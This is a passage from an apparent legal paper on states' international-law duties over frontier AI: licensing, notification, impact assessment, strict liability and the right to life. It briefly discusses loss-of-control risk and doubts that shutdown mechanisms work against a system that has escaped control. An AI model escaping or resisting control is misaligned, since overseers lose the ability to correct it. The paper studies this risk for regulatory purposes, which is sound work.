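Licensing is hard to time because a developer cannot test a model before it exists, whereas a government can inspect the plans of a chemical plant before anyone builds it. A single decision before training would rest on a forecast, and waiting until release would be too late to prevent damage during training or use inside the company. Article 6 also requires authorisation for major changes, so a regulator could give permission in stages, first for training on the basis of a forecast, then for use inside the company, and then for release once it had seen test results. Publishing the weights should need its own permission, because terminating a licence would have little effect once thousands of people have copies.

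Article 6 also covers activities already under way when the rules were introduced. A government that required licences only for future models, and did not examine equally dangerous ones already in use, would not be following it.

Notification is harder to adapt. When an activity affects a border river, the state of origin can usually identify one or two neighbours at risk. A frontier model could endanger almost every country, so the host would have to notify nearly all of them and, under Article 8, wait up to six months for their replies. Few governments would accept that delay for models that become outdated in about the same time. The customary duty is more flexible. According to Voigt, a state must notify and consult in good faith where an activity risks significant harm and consultation is necessary to decide how to prevent it. The host could probably meet this duty by sending all governments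 the same summary and consulting more closely with those that face a particular threat.

If consultation produces no agreement, the host may go ahead under Article 9, but it must take the other states' interests into account. The factors for balancing those interests in Article 10 include the economic viability of the activity, whether it could take place elsewhere or in another form, and the standards that the threatened state applies to its own comparable activities. A country that demanded that the United States license American AI companies while leaving its own unregulated would have a weak case.

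Article 14 also lets the host withhold data and information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets. With AI, this exception could cover most of what the host would otherwise have to share. A company's training methods are industrial secrets, and a government might regard almost any fact about a model's cyber capability as vital to security. The host also has a reason for secrecy that the article does not mention, since a detailed account of how a model helped to design a virus could help someone make it.

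But Article 14 also requires the host to provide as much information as possible under the circumstances. A sensible way to reconcile the two is to disclose the danger but withhold the method. The United States could tell another government that a model can break into a common type of hospital system, and which software to update first, without handing over the model or the working attack. Refusing to disclose anything would be hard to defend as good faith. If an attack were already under way, the *Corfu Channel* judgment would count strongly against silence, because Albania's failure to warn ships of the mines was central to the court's finding that it was responsible.

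### Impact assessment as a customary duty

Most of these details bind nobody unless states adopt them, but the duty to assess is an exception. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment when a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border. In the 2015 river cases, it explained that the principle applies to proposed activities generally, not only industrial ones. This matters for AI because a government could plausibly deny that training a model is an "industrial activity", but would struggle to argue that it falls outside the broader category.

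The assessment has to come before the project starts, and in *Pulp Mills* the Court also expected monitoring to continue, where necessary, throughout the project's life. International law does not specify what the assessment must contain. Each state decides that, taking into account the project's size and likely effects, and must use due diligence in doing so. A host state could therefore choose between government tests, tests by an independent laboratory and tests by the developer under official supervision, but it could not reasonably treat a company's press release as an assessment.

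The climate opinion also gives some support for assessing effects beyond the project itself. Foster reports that a state must consider an activity's downstream effects, and that Judges Bhandari and Cleveland applied this to decisions about oil and gas production because "fossil fuels are produced in order to be burned". By analogy, an assessment of an AI model should cover what people will do with it after release as well as the electricity its data centre consumes. The analogy is imperfect because companies do not train models so that criminals can misuse them. But misuse is a foreseeable result of releasing a capable model without safeguards, and a regulator that ignored it would miss most of the danger.

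The Court also indicated, as Foster notes, that states may assess the risks of greenhouse gas emissions through general procedures that cover many kinds of activity. This could suit AI, since a regulator that assessed frontier models as a class might not have to repeat the same work for every minor update. A model that can do something new would still need its own tests.

A state could object that the customary duty concerns only *environmental* impact assessment. The broad description of the environment in the 1996 opinion may answer this objection for a model that could help someone build a virus. If the model could only disable computer networks, the claimant would have to argue that nobody can exercise diligence over a danger without first examining it. This argument is persuasive about care in general, but the ICJ has not yet applied it to software.

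### Monitoring private networks

An assessment before release cannot reveal every way people will later use a model. Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, argues that the most important step a state can take against cyber harm is to monitor the networks and infrastructure on its territory, and that the duty of prevention should require this. Without a duty to monitor, a state could avoid responsibility by never checking its networks.

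The proposal goes well beyond settled law. Okwori acknowledges that states still disagree over whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. Even the *Tallinn Manual*, which holds that it does, rejects a general duty to monitor. Okwori also recognises that monitoring raises privacy concerns. A government that read all its citizens' traffic to protect foreigners might well violate the citizens' rights.

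ORF's *The responsibility to inspect due diligence in cyberspace* points out that the more a state monitors its networks, the more it "ought to have known", and the more likely it is to be liable when it fails to stop an attack. A cautious legal adviser might therefore recommend monitoring less. The environmental rule partly removes this incentive because it requires states to seek out information about risk. The incentive is stronger under the *Corfu Channel* rule, since a state that knows nothing has no duty to act. However, judges may infer knowledge from the circumstances, as they did with Albania in that case.

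For AI, states can avoid much of this dispute by supervising a few developers and large data centres. This is a much smaller task than watching everyone who uses the internet, and it has a firmer legal basis. The International Court of Justice expects effective monitoring of public and private operators, and Article 5 of the Prevention Articles requires suitable monitoring mechanisms. A regulator can ask a company to record dangerous requests, investigate users who make them repeatedly and report serious cases, without itself reading everyone's conversations. This still intrudes on privacy, because the company has to examine what users ask. Supervising developers also does not work once people run copies of a model on their own computers. Okwori's broader duty would matter most in that situation, but it is also hardest to reconcile with privacy there.

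### What host governments do now

By October 2026, no major host of AI developers had adopted the full set of measures, and none had a general licensing system for the largest training runs. The hosts' laws differ a good deal in what they require before and after a model's release.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the risk assessment that due diligence would demand. A company whose general-purpose model passes the threshold for "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice lists biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control among the risks these companies should examine. The Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, much as a state should act under Article 6 when an operator breaks the terms of its authorization.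 The Act also requires a way to stop certain high-risk systems safely, though Druzin and colleagues doubt how well such mechanisms would work against a system that had escaped control.

The AI Act is only partial evidence of diligence towards other countries. It requires companies to assess systemic risks "at Union level", so a company could comply without considering whether hospitals in Kenya were more exposed than those in France. The Act also does not set up a procedure for warning governments outside the Union. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Union has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

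The United States has less binding law at the federal level. Druzin and colleagues recount that President Biden's October 2023 order aimed to set industry standards, mostly on matters such as fraud and cybersecurity, and that the Trump administration revoked it. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because the government can't enforce it, the accord does not provide the legislation and enforcement that the Court described.

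The accord could even make the American position harder to defend. The International Court of Justice accepts that non-binding norms can help to determine what diligence requires. The Court was referring to international standards, and the accord is only a deal between one government and its own companies. But if the companies and the President all regard an outside auditor as practicable, the United States could hardly tell a threatened state that requiring one would be unreasonable.

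Binding American rules on AI come mainly from the states, including California, New York and Illinois. These laws count towards the country's due diligence because international law treats the organs of a territorial unit as organs of the state. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024, as Druzin and colleagues record, but signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act a year later. The act requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which requires incident reports within 72 hours, takes effect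 on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California's law is evidence of diligence because it covers the relevant kind of danger and allows the state to impose fines. But it relies on the developer's own assessment and does not require official approval before release. Developers report to Californian officials, who have no duty under the act to warn foreign governments. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the United States would lose its best evidence that it has exercised due diligence.

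China's system looks stricter on paper. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. In practice this is closer to prior authorisation than anything in American law. However, the measures concentrate on content and social stability, and they exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China. A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally without the measures applying. Rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect in July 2026 according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, address a different problem. China can show that it is able to control its developers, which is a reason to expect more of it,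 but its controls on speech do not prove that it has taken care to prevent harm abroad, such as a pandemic.

All three have done less to inform other states than to regulate companies. The hotline that China and the United States agreed on in September 2026 could carry the emergency notices that Article 17 describes, but only between those two countries. There are better precedents for testing. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. This shows that a developer can give a foreign government access to an unreleased model without giving up its secrets, though it does not prove that either government felt bound to do the testing.

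### Whether the standard is too vague to break

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that due diligence is useless as a rule. If the law requires only reasonable efforts, and each state decides what its assessments contain, a government can always point to some committee or code of conduct and claim to have complied. Mayer complains that the Court gave no concrete way to tell whether a state has met its climate duties, and this criticism applies even more to AI, which has no comparable treaties.

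Besson replies that a standard can vary from case to case and still give a definite answer. Judges have to reason afresh each time, as national courts do when they decide whether a driver or a doctor was negligent. This argument is convincing where a court regularly hears cases, but less convincing for AI. No court has yet decided a case of this kind, and a host state may never agree to appear before one, so for now each government largely judges for itself whether it has taken enough care.

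Technical standards could make the duty more precise. Besson notes that in *Pulp Mills* the Court referred to a European document on the best available techniques for paper mills, which both parties had accepted as the industry reference. A similar document for AI might specify which capabilities to test and what safeguards to require at each level. But Besson is wary of the trend toward such standards, because judges may check procedures and defer to experts instead of asking whether the state behaved reasonably. The danger is greater in AI, where many of the experts work for the companies that the standards would restrain. A state that required every test on a list, saw alarming results and approved the model anyway would still have failed in its duty.

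Another reply is that courts can find a breach without a precise standard. A state that knows of a grave danger, has affordable means to reduce it and uses none of them has not made reasonable efforts on any definition of "reasonable". Courts have found breaches on this basis. In the Bosnian genocide case, the ICJ held that Serbia had significant means of influencing the Bosnian Serb authorities and had not used them to try to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. The Court did not need to decide exactly how much pressure would have been enough.

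In the same judgment, the Court held that a state cannot justify inaction by showing that its own efforts would have failed, since the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. This weakens a common excuse in AI policy, that restraint by one country is pointless because a rival will build the same system anyway. A host state could still argue that competition affects how much restraint is reasonable, because AI has benefits to weigh against prevention and genocide has none, but it could not use competition to justify doing nothing.

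This reply works against a state that has done nothing, but the United States and China have both taken some action. If a claimant accused either state of failing to regulate AI in general, that state could answer with a list of its laws. The claimant would have a stronger case if it focused on one model and one omission. For example, it could ask whether any American authority assessed the danger to other countries before a company released a model that the company itself had rated as critically dangerous. If none had, the United States would have to explain why an assessment was unreasonable when it had the specialists to carry one out. The claimant would be much less likely to show that the United States was obliged to use licences if it had chosen mandatory audits instead, because the law leaves that choice to the state.

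## Ultra-hazardous activities and liability without fault

A state that takes every reasonable precaution over an AI model has met its duty of prevention, so victims abroad have no claim under that duty if the model still causes a disaster. Judges and treaty negotiators have thought this unfair for a few activities, which lawyers call *ultra-hazardous* because care cannot remove the danger. For these activities they have imposed *strict liability*, under which even a careful party must pay. A claimant who showed that frontier AI is ultra-hazardous would still have to show that strict liability applies to states and not only to companies.

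### From a flooded mine to the Hague lectures

In 1860 water from a new reservoir in Lancashire broke through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner Rylands had hired competent contractors to build the reservoir and did not know about the shafts, but he still had to pay. Mr Justice Blackburn reasoned in 1866 that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords upheld the decision in *Rylands v Fletcher* in 1868, and Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

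American courts developed a similar doctrine, which the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, summarises in its Restatements. The first Restatement, of 1938, called an activity ultrahazardous if it was uncommon and carried a risk of serious harm that the utmost care could not eliminate. The second, of 1977, used the term "abnormally dangerous" instead and listed six factors, including whether the activity suited its location and whether its value to the community outweighed the danger. The third, of 2010, returned to two conditions, that the activity is uncommon and that it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". Blasting with explosives is the usual example.

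Strict liability also affects behaviour differently from liability for negligence. A quarry owner who pays only for accidents caused by her negligence has a reason to blast carefully. If she must pay for every accident, she also has a reason to consider not blasting, because care cannot prevent them all.

Wilfred Jenks, a British international lawyer, applied the idea of ultra-hazardous activities to relations between states in his 1966 lectures at the Hague Academy of International Law. He called an activity ultra-hazardous if an accident, however improbable, could have such far-reaching consequences that the ordinary rules of liability would cause serious injustice. He was thinking of activities such as nuclear power and space flight, and he wanted states to adopt a declaration of principles covering ultra-hazardous activities in general.

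### Who pays under the treaties

States negotiated separate treaties for particular activities rather than adopting a general declaration, and these treaties place the cost on different parties. The limits in the table are in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit of the International Monetary Fund worth somewhat more than a US dollar.

| Activity and treaty | Who is liable without fault | Limit on that liability | Further money |
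|---|---|---|---|
| Space objects that do damage on the ground (1972 Liability Convention) | The launching state | None | Any other launching state is liable for the whole sum |
| Nuclear power (Vienna Convention as revised in 1997) | The operator of the plant | National law may set a cap, normally of at least 300 million SDRs | Public funds, and an international top-up under a separate convention |
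| Oil carried by tanker (1992 conventions) | The shipowner | At most 59.7 million SDRs at first | An international fund, up to a normal total of 135 million SDRs at first |

The nuclear and oil figures come from the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006). After the tanker *Erika* sank off France in December 1999, states raised the two oil limits to 89.77 million and 203 million SDRs.

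The space convention places the heaviest burden on states. A launching state is one that launches an object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. A launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if a private company built and launched the satellite, so the victim does not have to attribute the company's conduct to the state. But for damage to another country's satellite in orbit, the victim must prove fault.

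The nuclear conventions direct nearly all claims to the operator of the plant, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Victims therefore know whom to sue, and suppliers can sell to the industry without risking ruinous liability. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. Under the convention covering oil tankers, the shipowner is liable and a company that charters the ship is not, even if that company actually operates it. In the International Law Commission's view, these rules all place primary liability on the party that controls the risk most effectively or can pay.

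Operators give up the defence that they were careful, and in exchange their liability is capped. The caps make insurance affordable and keep useful industries going, but the Commission warned that a cap set too low could become a "licence to pollute". Most of these treaties remove the cap if the operator was at fault.

### Cosmos 954 and Chernobyl

Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit on 24 January 1978 and broke up over Canada, scattering debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. According to the Canadian statement of claim in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally so. Canada also complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning before the satellite came down.

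The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed only C$6,041,174.70, leaving out the cost of American help and what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway (Schwartz and Berlin, *After the Fall*, 1982). After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and about a fifth of the full cost. The agreement, reproduced in UNOOSA's *Disintegration of COSMOS 954 over Canadian territory in 1978* (1981), describes the payment as a "full and final settlement" and does not mention liability.

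The case shows that a state can obtain money under the convention without proving negligence, but it is much weaker evidence of a general customary rule. Both countries had joined the convention, so a payment under it is little guide to what they would have owed without it, and the Soviet Union did not admit liability. Canada had also argued that the satellite's mere entry violated its sovereignty under general international law, but Schwartz and Berlin considered that claim "extremely weak". The United States had likewise admitted no liability in 1955, when it paid Japan $2 million for injuries from a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific.

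The Chernobyl accident tested customary international law more directly. In April 1986 a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Several governments restricted sales of milk, vegetables or sheep and compensated their own farmers. The Soviet Union had not joined the nuclear liability conventions, so a claim for the damage would have had to rest mainly on customary law. No state brought one, although Britain and Sweden reserved the right to do so.

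This silence counts against a customary rule of strict state liability but does not disprove one. Governments with reactors of their own had a political reason to avoid setting a precedent, whatever they believed the law to be. Within months they negotiated two conventions, on early notification of nuclear accidents and on assistance after them, but neither makes the state where an accident happens liable for the damage.

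### Why the Commission rejected strict state liability

The International Law Commission took up the subject in 1978 as liability for the harmful consequences of lawful acts. Barbosa, who took charge of it in 1985, at first proposed that the state of origin should pay without proof of fault. Pemmaraju recalls that opponents objected that the activities were lawful. Developing countries were wary of being held liable for foreign-run plants. They had in mind the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal, where the American company Union Carbide controlled the plant through its Indian subsidiary. If the gas had crossed a border, strict state liability would have made India pay. By 1994 Barbosa had moved strict liability to the operator and made the state liable only for failures of due diligence.

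The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) proposed another compromise. Significant transboundary harm would give rise to "compensation or other relief", but the states concerned would negotiate the amount. They would consider ten factors, including how careful the state of origin had been and how much each side benefited from the activity. The victim was not to bear the entire loss, but a careful state might have paid very little.

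In 1997 the Commission separated prevention from liability and dealt with prevention first, which produced the Prevention Articles. When it returned to liability, it gave up the idea of making states the main debtors. Under Principle 4 of the 2006 principles, a state that hosts a hazardous activity should ensure that foreign victims can obtain prompt and adequate compensation. To do so, it should:

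- make the operator, or another suitable person or company, liable without proof of fault;
- require insurance or other financial security;
- where appropriate, require the industry to set up a fund;
- ensure that more money is available if all this falls short.

The International Law Commission explained that the state itself does not necessarily have to pay. "Adequate" compensation may also be less than full, whereas a state that breaches international law owes full reparation. Like the Prevention Articles, the principles cover only activities that cause harm through their physical consequences, so applying them to software raises the same difficulty.

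The principles are not binding, and the Commission did not try to establish which of them were already customary law, in whole or in part. They have had little influence in court. A UN General Assembly document of June 2013 lists five international decisions in which states or judges had invoked the Prevention Articles, but its compilers found none that had invoked the principles.

### Whether custom makes a careful state pay

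Customary international law almost certainly has no general rule requiring a state to pay for harm from ultra-hazardous activities when it has taken proper care. The International Law Commission found in 2006 that states accepted such liability "essentially" only for outer space, where a treaty imposes it.

A minority of lawyers disagree. Canada made their case in 1979, in a claim reproduced by JAXA. It argued that absolute liability had become a general principle of law because many treaties apply it to activities with "a high degree of risk". National law gives the argument some support, since many legal systems impose strict liability for dangerous activities. The Indian Supreme Court went further than most in December 1986, when it ruled on a gas leak in Delhi and refused to let operators of hazardous plants plead that the damage was unforeseeable.

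The weakness of the minority view is that most of these treaties and national laws make the operator pay, rather than the state. At most, a principle drawn from them would require states to let victims recover money from the company responsible. Some commentators regard a duty to ensure compensation as customary law, and that claim is more plausible than one for strict state liability. But such a duty would give the victims of an AI disaster a right to sue a company, which is much less useful if the company is bankrupt.

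The minority view is strongest for activities like the one behind Canada's claim, in which a state itself launched a nuclear reactor into orbit. It is weaker for AI, because private companies do most of the work and no treaty makes states strictly liable for it. Classifying AI as ultra-hazardous would still matter to courts that apply a national doctrine of strict liability and to governments drafting new laws. It could also justify demanding greater care under the existing duty of prevention.

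### Whether frontier AI fits the criteria

AI could certainly cause damage grave enough to meet the definitions' requirement of severity. That nearly satisfies Jenks's definition of an ultra-hazardous activity, because he did not require an accident to be likely. The American tests are harder to meet because they also depend on how far care can reduce the risk and how common the activity is.

Loss of control fits the condition about care fairly well. Developers have no method that guarantees a very capable system will do what they intend, so some danger may remain after they have taken every reasonable precaution. But the risk must also be foreseeable and highly significant, and experts disagree about whether the risk of losing control is either.

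Misuse does not fit well with the condition that the danger remain even when "all actors" exercise reasonable care. Someone who uses a model to make a virus is not exercising such care, and the danger might disappear if everyone did. American courts have generally refused to treat gun sales as abnormally dangerous for the similar reason that the harm comes from what buyers do with the guns. Several of the treaties also excuse the operator if the damage was *wholly* the result of a third party's intentional wrongdoing. A claimant could answer that a developer who released a dangerous model without safeguards had contributed to the damage. That seems right, but it means arguing about the developer's fault, which strict liability was supposed to avoid.

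The general-purpose objection concerns how common the activity is. The same model may translate letters, write software and help to design medicines, and it would be absurd to call all of these uses ultra-hazardous. The Commission's view that risk usually depends on the particular application supports this objection. Those who disagree can reply that the law should define the activity more narrowly, as training the most capable models. Only a few companies do this, even though millions of people use AI, just as few companies run nuclear reactors even though almost everyone uses electricity.

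This reply works for training but less well for release. The commentary to the third Restatement treats electric wires and gas mains as common, even where one company runs them, because they reach most buildings. A developer whose model reaches hundreds of millions of people could argue that its release is common for the same reason. That would be strange, since the danger does not shrink as the number of users grows. A legislature could avoid this result by dropping the common-usage condition and defining the activity by what a model can do.

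Tracing the harm to its source may be harder still, and strict liability does not remove the need to prove causation. A reactor is in a fixed place, and a falling satellite is fairly easy to trace. One fragment of Cosmos 954 had Cyrillic lettering on it. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, its records may show who used the model and for what. Once people have downloaded and modified the weights, there may be no such records. The 2006 principles define the operator as whoever is in command or control of the activity at the time of the incident. That would often be the user, who probably could not pay. A treaty could direct claims to the developer instead, as the nuclear conventions direct them to the plant's operator. The developer might object that a plant's operator can still shut down the reactor, while a developer cannot shut down copies of a model that others have downloaded.

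On balance, training and releasing the most capable models resembles running a reactor more than launching a satellite, because private companies do it for profit and harm from the worst accident could cross many borders. The space convention's rule is more attractive to a threatened country because it would make the host government pay for damage its companies cause, but the governments that host those companies would have to accept it.

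### Proposals for strict AI liability

Legal scholars have mostly proposed strict liability for companies. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous. He considers ordinary negligence law too weak because judges would ask whether a developer omitted a known precaution, when the larger problem may be that nobody knows how to make the system safe.

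Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the example of nuclear power to recommend that developers of frontier models bear sole, strict liability for the gravest AI incidents, capped by law and backed by mandatory insurance. This is close to what Principle 4 recommends for hazardous activities, so a government that adopted the plan and opened it to foreign victims would be following the Commission's advice.

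Legislators have been more cautious. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, with a cap of €2 million for death or injury, which would cover very little of the harm from a pandemic. The European Commission proposed milder, fault-based rules in 2022 and abandoned them in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software and do not require proof of fault, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective.

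### Debts that nobody could pay

All these schemes rely on the threat of a future payment, and that threat weakens as the possible disaster grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $1 trillion risks killing 100 million people, and that a court would value each life at $1 million. The harm would come to $100 trillion, but the company can't lose more than the $1 trillion it is worth.

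The expected harm is therefore $100 billion, while the company's expected liability is only $1 billion. Suppose a safety measure costing $5 billion would halve the risk. It would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $500 million, so liability gives the company too little reason to buy it.

Economists call it the judgment-proof problem when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. Strict liability does not solve this, because it relieves victims of having to prove fault but does not increase the money available to compensate them. Making the host state liable would help with medium-sized disasters, but few states could pay for the largest. If a disaster left nobody alive to claim, the company could expect to pay nothing. Liability would then give its directors no further reason to avoid the disaster,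 though they would still have other reasons, including their own survival.

Compulsory insurance deals with part of the problem. The company pays a premium every year, before any disaster, and the insurer can insist on tests and inspections. But the International Law Commission noted that insurers need to identify the risk precisely and estimate how many claims it may produce. For AI catastrophes, they have no past record to help them. An insurer also pays only up to the policy limit. If the limit is $10 billion, it loses the same amount whether the damage is $10 billion or $100 trillion, so it has little reason to care about the difference. A government could charge developers a fee based on the full expected harm, as Trout suggests in a second paper, but it would have to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

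Weil's main answer is to make developers pay for near misses. If a smaller accident shows that a developer also risked a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that larger risk while the developer can still pay and the victims are alive. In the example, suppose that this kind of conduct leads to a smaller accident half the time. Damages of $200 billion per accident would make the developer's expected payment $100 billion, equal to the expected harm, so the developer would have good reason to buy the $5 billion safety measure.

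Near-miss liability works only if a warning comes before the catastrophe, and the first serious failure of a very capable system might be the catastrophe itself. Judges would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. The proposal is easier to introduce in national courts than between states, because the International Law Commission took it as a guiding principle that damages should not punish.

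Cosmos 954 was a near miss. Lethal fragments of its nuclear reactor fell mostly on thinly populated land. Canada claimed the cost of finding and removing them, and the Soviet Union paid half. Neither the claim nor the settlement covered the harm the debris could have done if it had fallen on Toronto.

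## The duty to protect life

Human rights treaties protect individuals, mainly from their own governments, whereas the rules on transboundary harm protect states from one another. The right to life has no test of "physical consequences", so relying on it avoids one difficulty with the Prevention Articles. A claimant still has to show that the threat is real enough to trigger the duty and that the state owes the duty to the people at risk.

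### What the treaties require

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty with more than 170 parties, prohibits arbitrary killing and requires states to protect the right to life by law. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives similar protection in the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Both treaties impose obligations only on states. Druzin and colleagues note that a set of UN guiding principles on companies' responsibility to respect human rights creates no legal obligation.

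An AI company that causes deaths therefore does not itself violate either treaty, but the state that failed to control it may, because both treaties place a positive obligation on states to take steps to protect life.

The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) gives the fullest account of this obligation under the Covenant. The Committee's 18 independent experts monitor how states apply the treaty. Its comments do not bind states, but the ICJ said in its 2010 *Diallo* judgment that it should give great weight to the Committee's interpretation.

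According to the Human Rights Committee, states must adopt laws or other measures to protect life from all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private persons and companies. The standard is again due diligence, and a state may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies.

The comment discusses AI only in the form of autonomous weapons. In the Committee's view, states should not develop and use these weapons unless they have established that the weapons comply with the right to life. Two other passages are more useful here. States should, when necessary, prepare plans for disasters such as "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". They must also take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state groups. If an AI model could give terrorists real help in making a virus, a claimant could base a claim on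 that duty without relying on the precautionary principle, but would still need evidence that the model gave such help.

### When a danger triggers the duty

The best-known test for a threat to life comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). In 1988 a London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, and the family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The European Court of Human Rights held that the authorities violate Article 2 if they knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person or persons and did not take reasonable steps to avoid it. The Court did not want to place an impossible burden on the police, who cannot guard everyone against every crime. The family lost because they could not show that the police knew or should have known of such a risk.

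*Osman* fits most extreme AI risks poorly, because a government will rarely know who might misuse a model or whom they might kill. But the European Court of Human Rights takes a broader approach when the danger comes from an activity that the state can regulate. Its leading judgment, *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), concerned slum houses built close to a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul.

Three experts inspected the tip for a local court and reported on 7 May 1991. They explained that rotting waste produces methane, that methane can explode when mixed with air in a certain proportion, and that the tip had no means of preventing this. The nearest homes were fifty metres away. By mid-June the report had reached four local councils, the provincial governor and the Prime Minister's Environment Office, which urged the authorities to correct the faults. Three of the councils instead asked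 the court to set the report aside. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and the refuse buried about ten homes and killed 39 people, including nine of Maşallah Öneryıldız's relatives.

Turkey argued that it had no duty to take preventive measures without an immediate danger, and that nobody could move a tip overnight after more than twenty years of use. The Court rejected both arguments. According to InforMEA's summary of the judgment, authorities at several levels knew of a real and immediate risk to people living near the tip. The danger was immediate because it already existed and could kill people at any time. The explosion did not have to be imminent, since it came almost two years after the warning. The Court also thought that a gas-extraction system could have been effective without excessive cost to the state.

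Two judges disagreed with the finding against Turkey when a smaller chamber first decided the case in 2002, but even they accepted, in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Türmen and Maruste*, that both mayors knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk.

The European Court of Human Rights extended the duty to protect life to "any activity, whether public or not" that may put life at stake. For dangerous activities, states need rules suited to the activity's special features and level of risk. The rules must cover licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and must provide a way to find faults. The public also has a right to information about the danger. These requirements are close to those in the Prevention Articles, but the state owes them to the people at risk, whenever the harm would fall within its jurisdiction.

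The duty extends to natural hazards. In July 2000 mudslides struck the Russian town of Tyrnauz, where the authorities had neither repaired damaged defences nor set up a warning system, although a research institute had asked them to. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the Court found that Russia had violated Article 2. It left states a wide choice of means, but gave them more latitude over natural disasters than over dangerous human activities. AI development falls into the second category, so a host state could expect less latitude.

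*Kotilainen v. Finland* (2020) is probably a better precedent for the misuse of AI. In September 2008 a student shot dead ten people at a college in Kauhajoki. The police had interviewed him the day before about videos of himself shooting, and had let him keep his gun. The Court accepted that the police could not have known of a real and immediate risk to identifiable people. It still found that Finland had violated Article 2, because firearms are so dangerous that the police owed special diligence, and taking the gun away would have been a reasonable precaution. Unlike the Finnish police, an AI regulator will seldom have a suspect. But the case shows that a state can violate the right to life by leaving a dangerous tool in someone's hands, even when it does not know who the victims will be.

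The Court went furthest on uncertainty in *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (January 2025). For decades, criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned toxic waste in the Terra dei Fuochi ("land of fires"), a part of Campania where about 2.9 million people live. Citing a precautionary approach, the Court held that residents did not have to prove that the pollution had caused any particular illness, because Italy had long known of the general risk and had a duty to investigate it.

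*Cannavacciuolo* helps a claimant who cannot trace a death to a cause, but it does not settle the main uncertainty about AI, which is whether loss of control is a danger at all. Experts disagree about that. In *Cannavacciuolo*, everyone agreed that the waste was there, and studies had linked it to disease, so the doubt was about its effect on particular people.

### The argument from precaution to a duty to regulate AI

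Druzin and colleagues try to overcome that uncertainty by combining the right to life with the precautionary principle. Their article argues in seven steps.

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but nobody can rule it out.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it covers public health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment.
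3. The principle requires states to act against a grave but uncertain threat, and does not merely allow them to.
4. States must protect life, under treaties or custom, from threats of every kind. These include private companies and, by analogy with the mudslides in *Budayeva*, a machine that no human controls.
5. A state must also address threats that arise on its territory and endanger people elsewhere.
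6. A threat does not have to be proven or imminent, because human rights bodies have already built precaution into the right to life.
7. States must therefore assess the risk from AI and put in place laws and institutions to control it.

Druzin and colleagues leave the details of regulation to others, but they think the burden of proof should fall on developers, who should understand their products best. They also suggest that states should not authorise the sale of AI products until someone fully understands their potential harms, including any existential threat. No developer of a frontier model could meet that condition today, so the suggestion amounts to a ban. They concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and they note that in *Pulp Mills* the ICJ declined to infer such a reversal from the precautionary approach.

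Druzin and colleagues also invoke the state's duty not to take life arbitrarily. Under the Covenant, a killing is arbitrary if it is disproportionate to its purpose, and they reason that no purpose could justify human extinction. That is true, but a government that permits AI research accepts only a chance of extinction. If any chance of an infinitely bad result made an activity disproportionate, a government could not permit research on dangerous viruses, even to develop vaccines. The argument therefore requires some idea of how likely extinction is, as precaution does.

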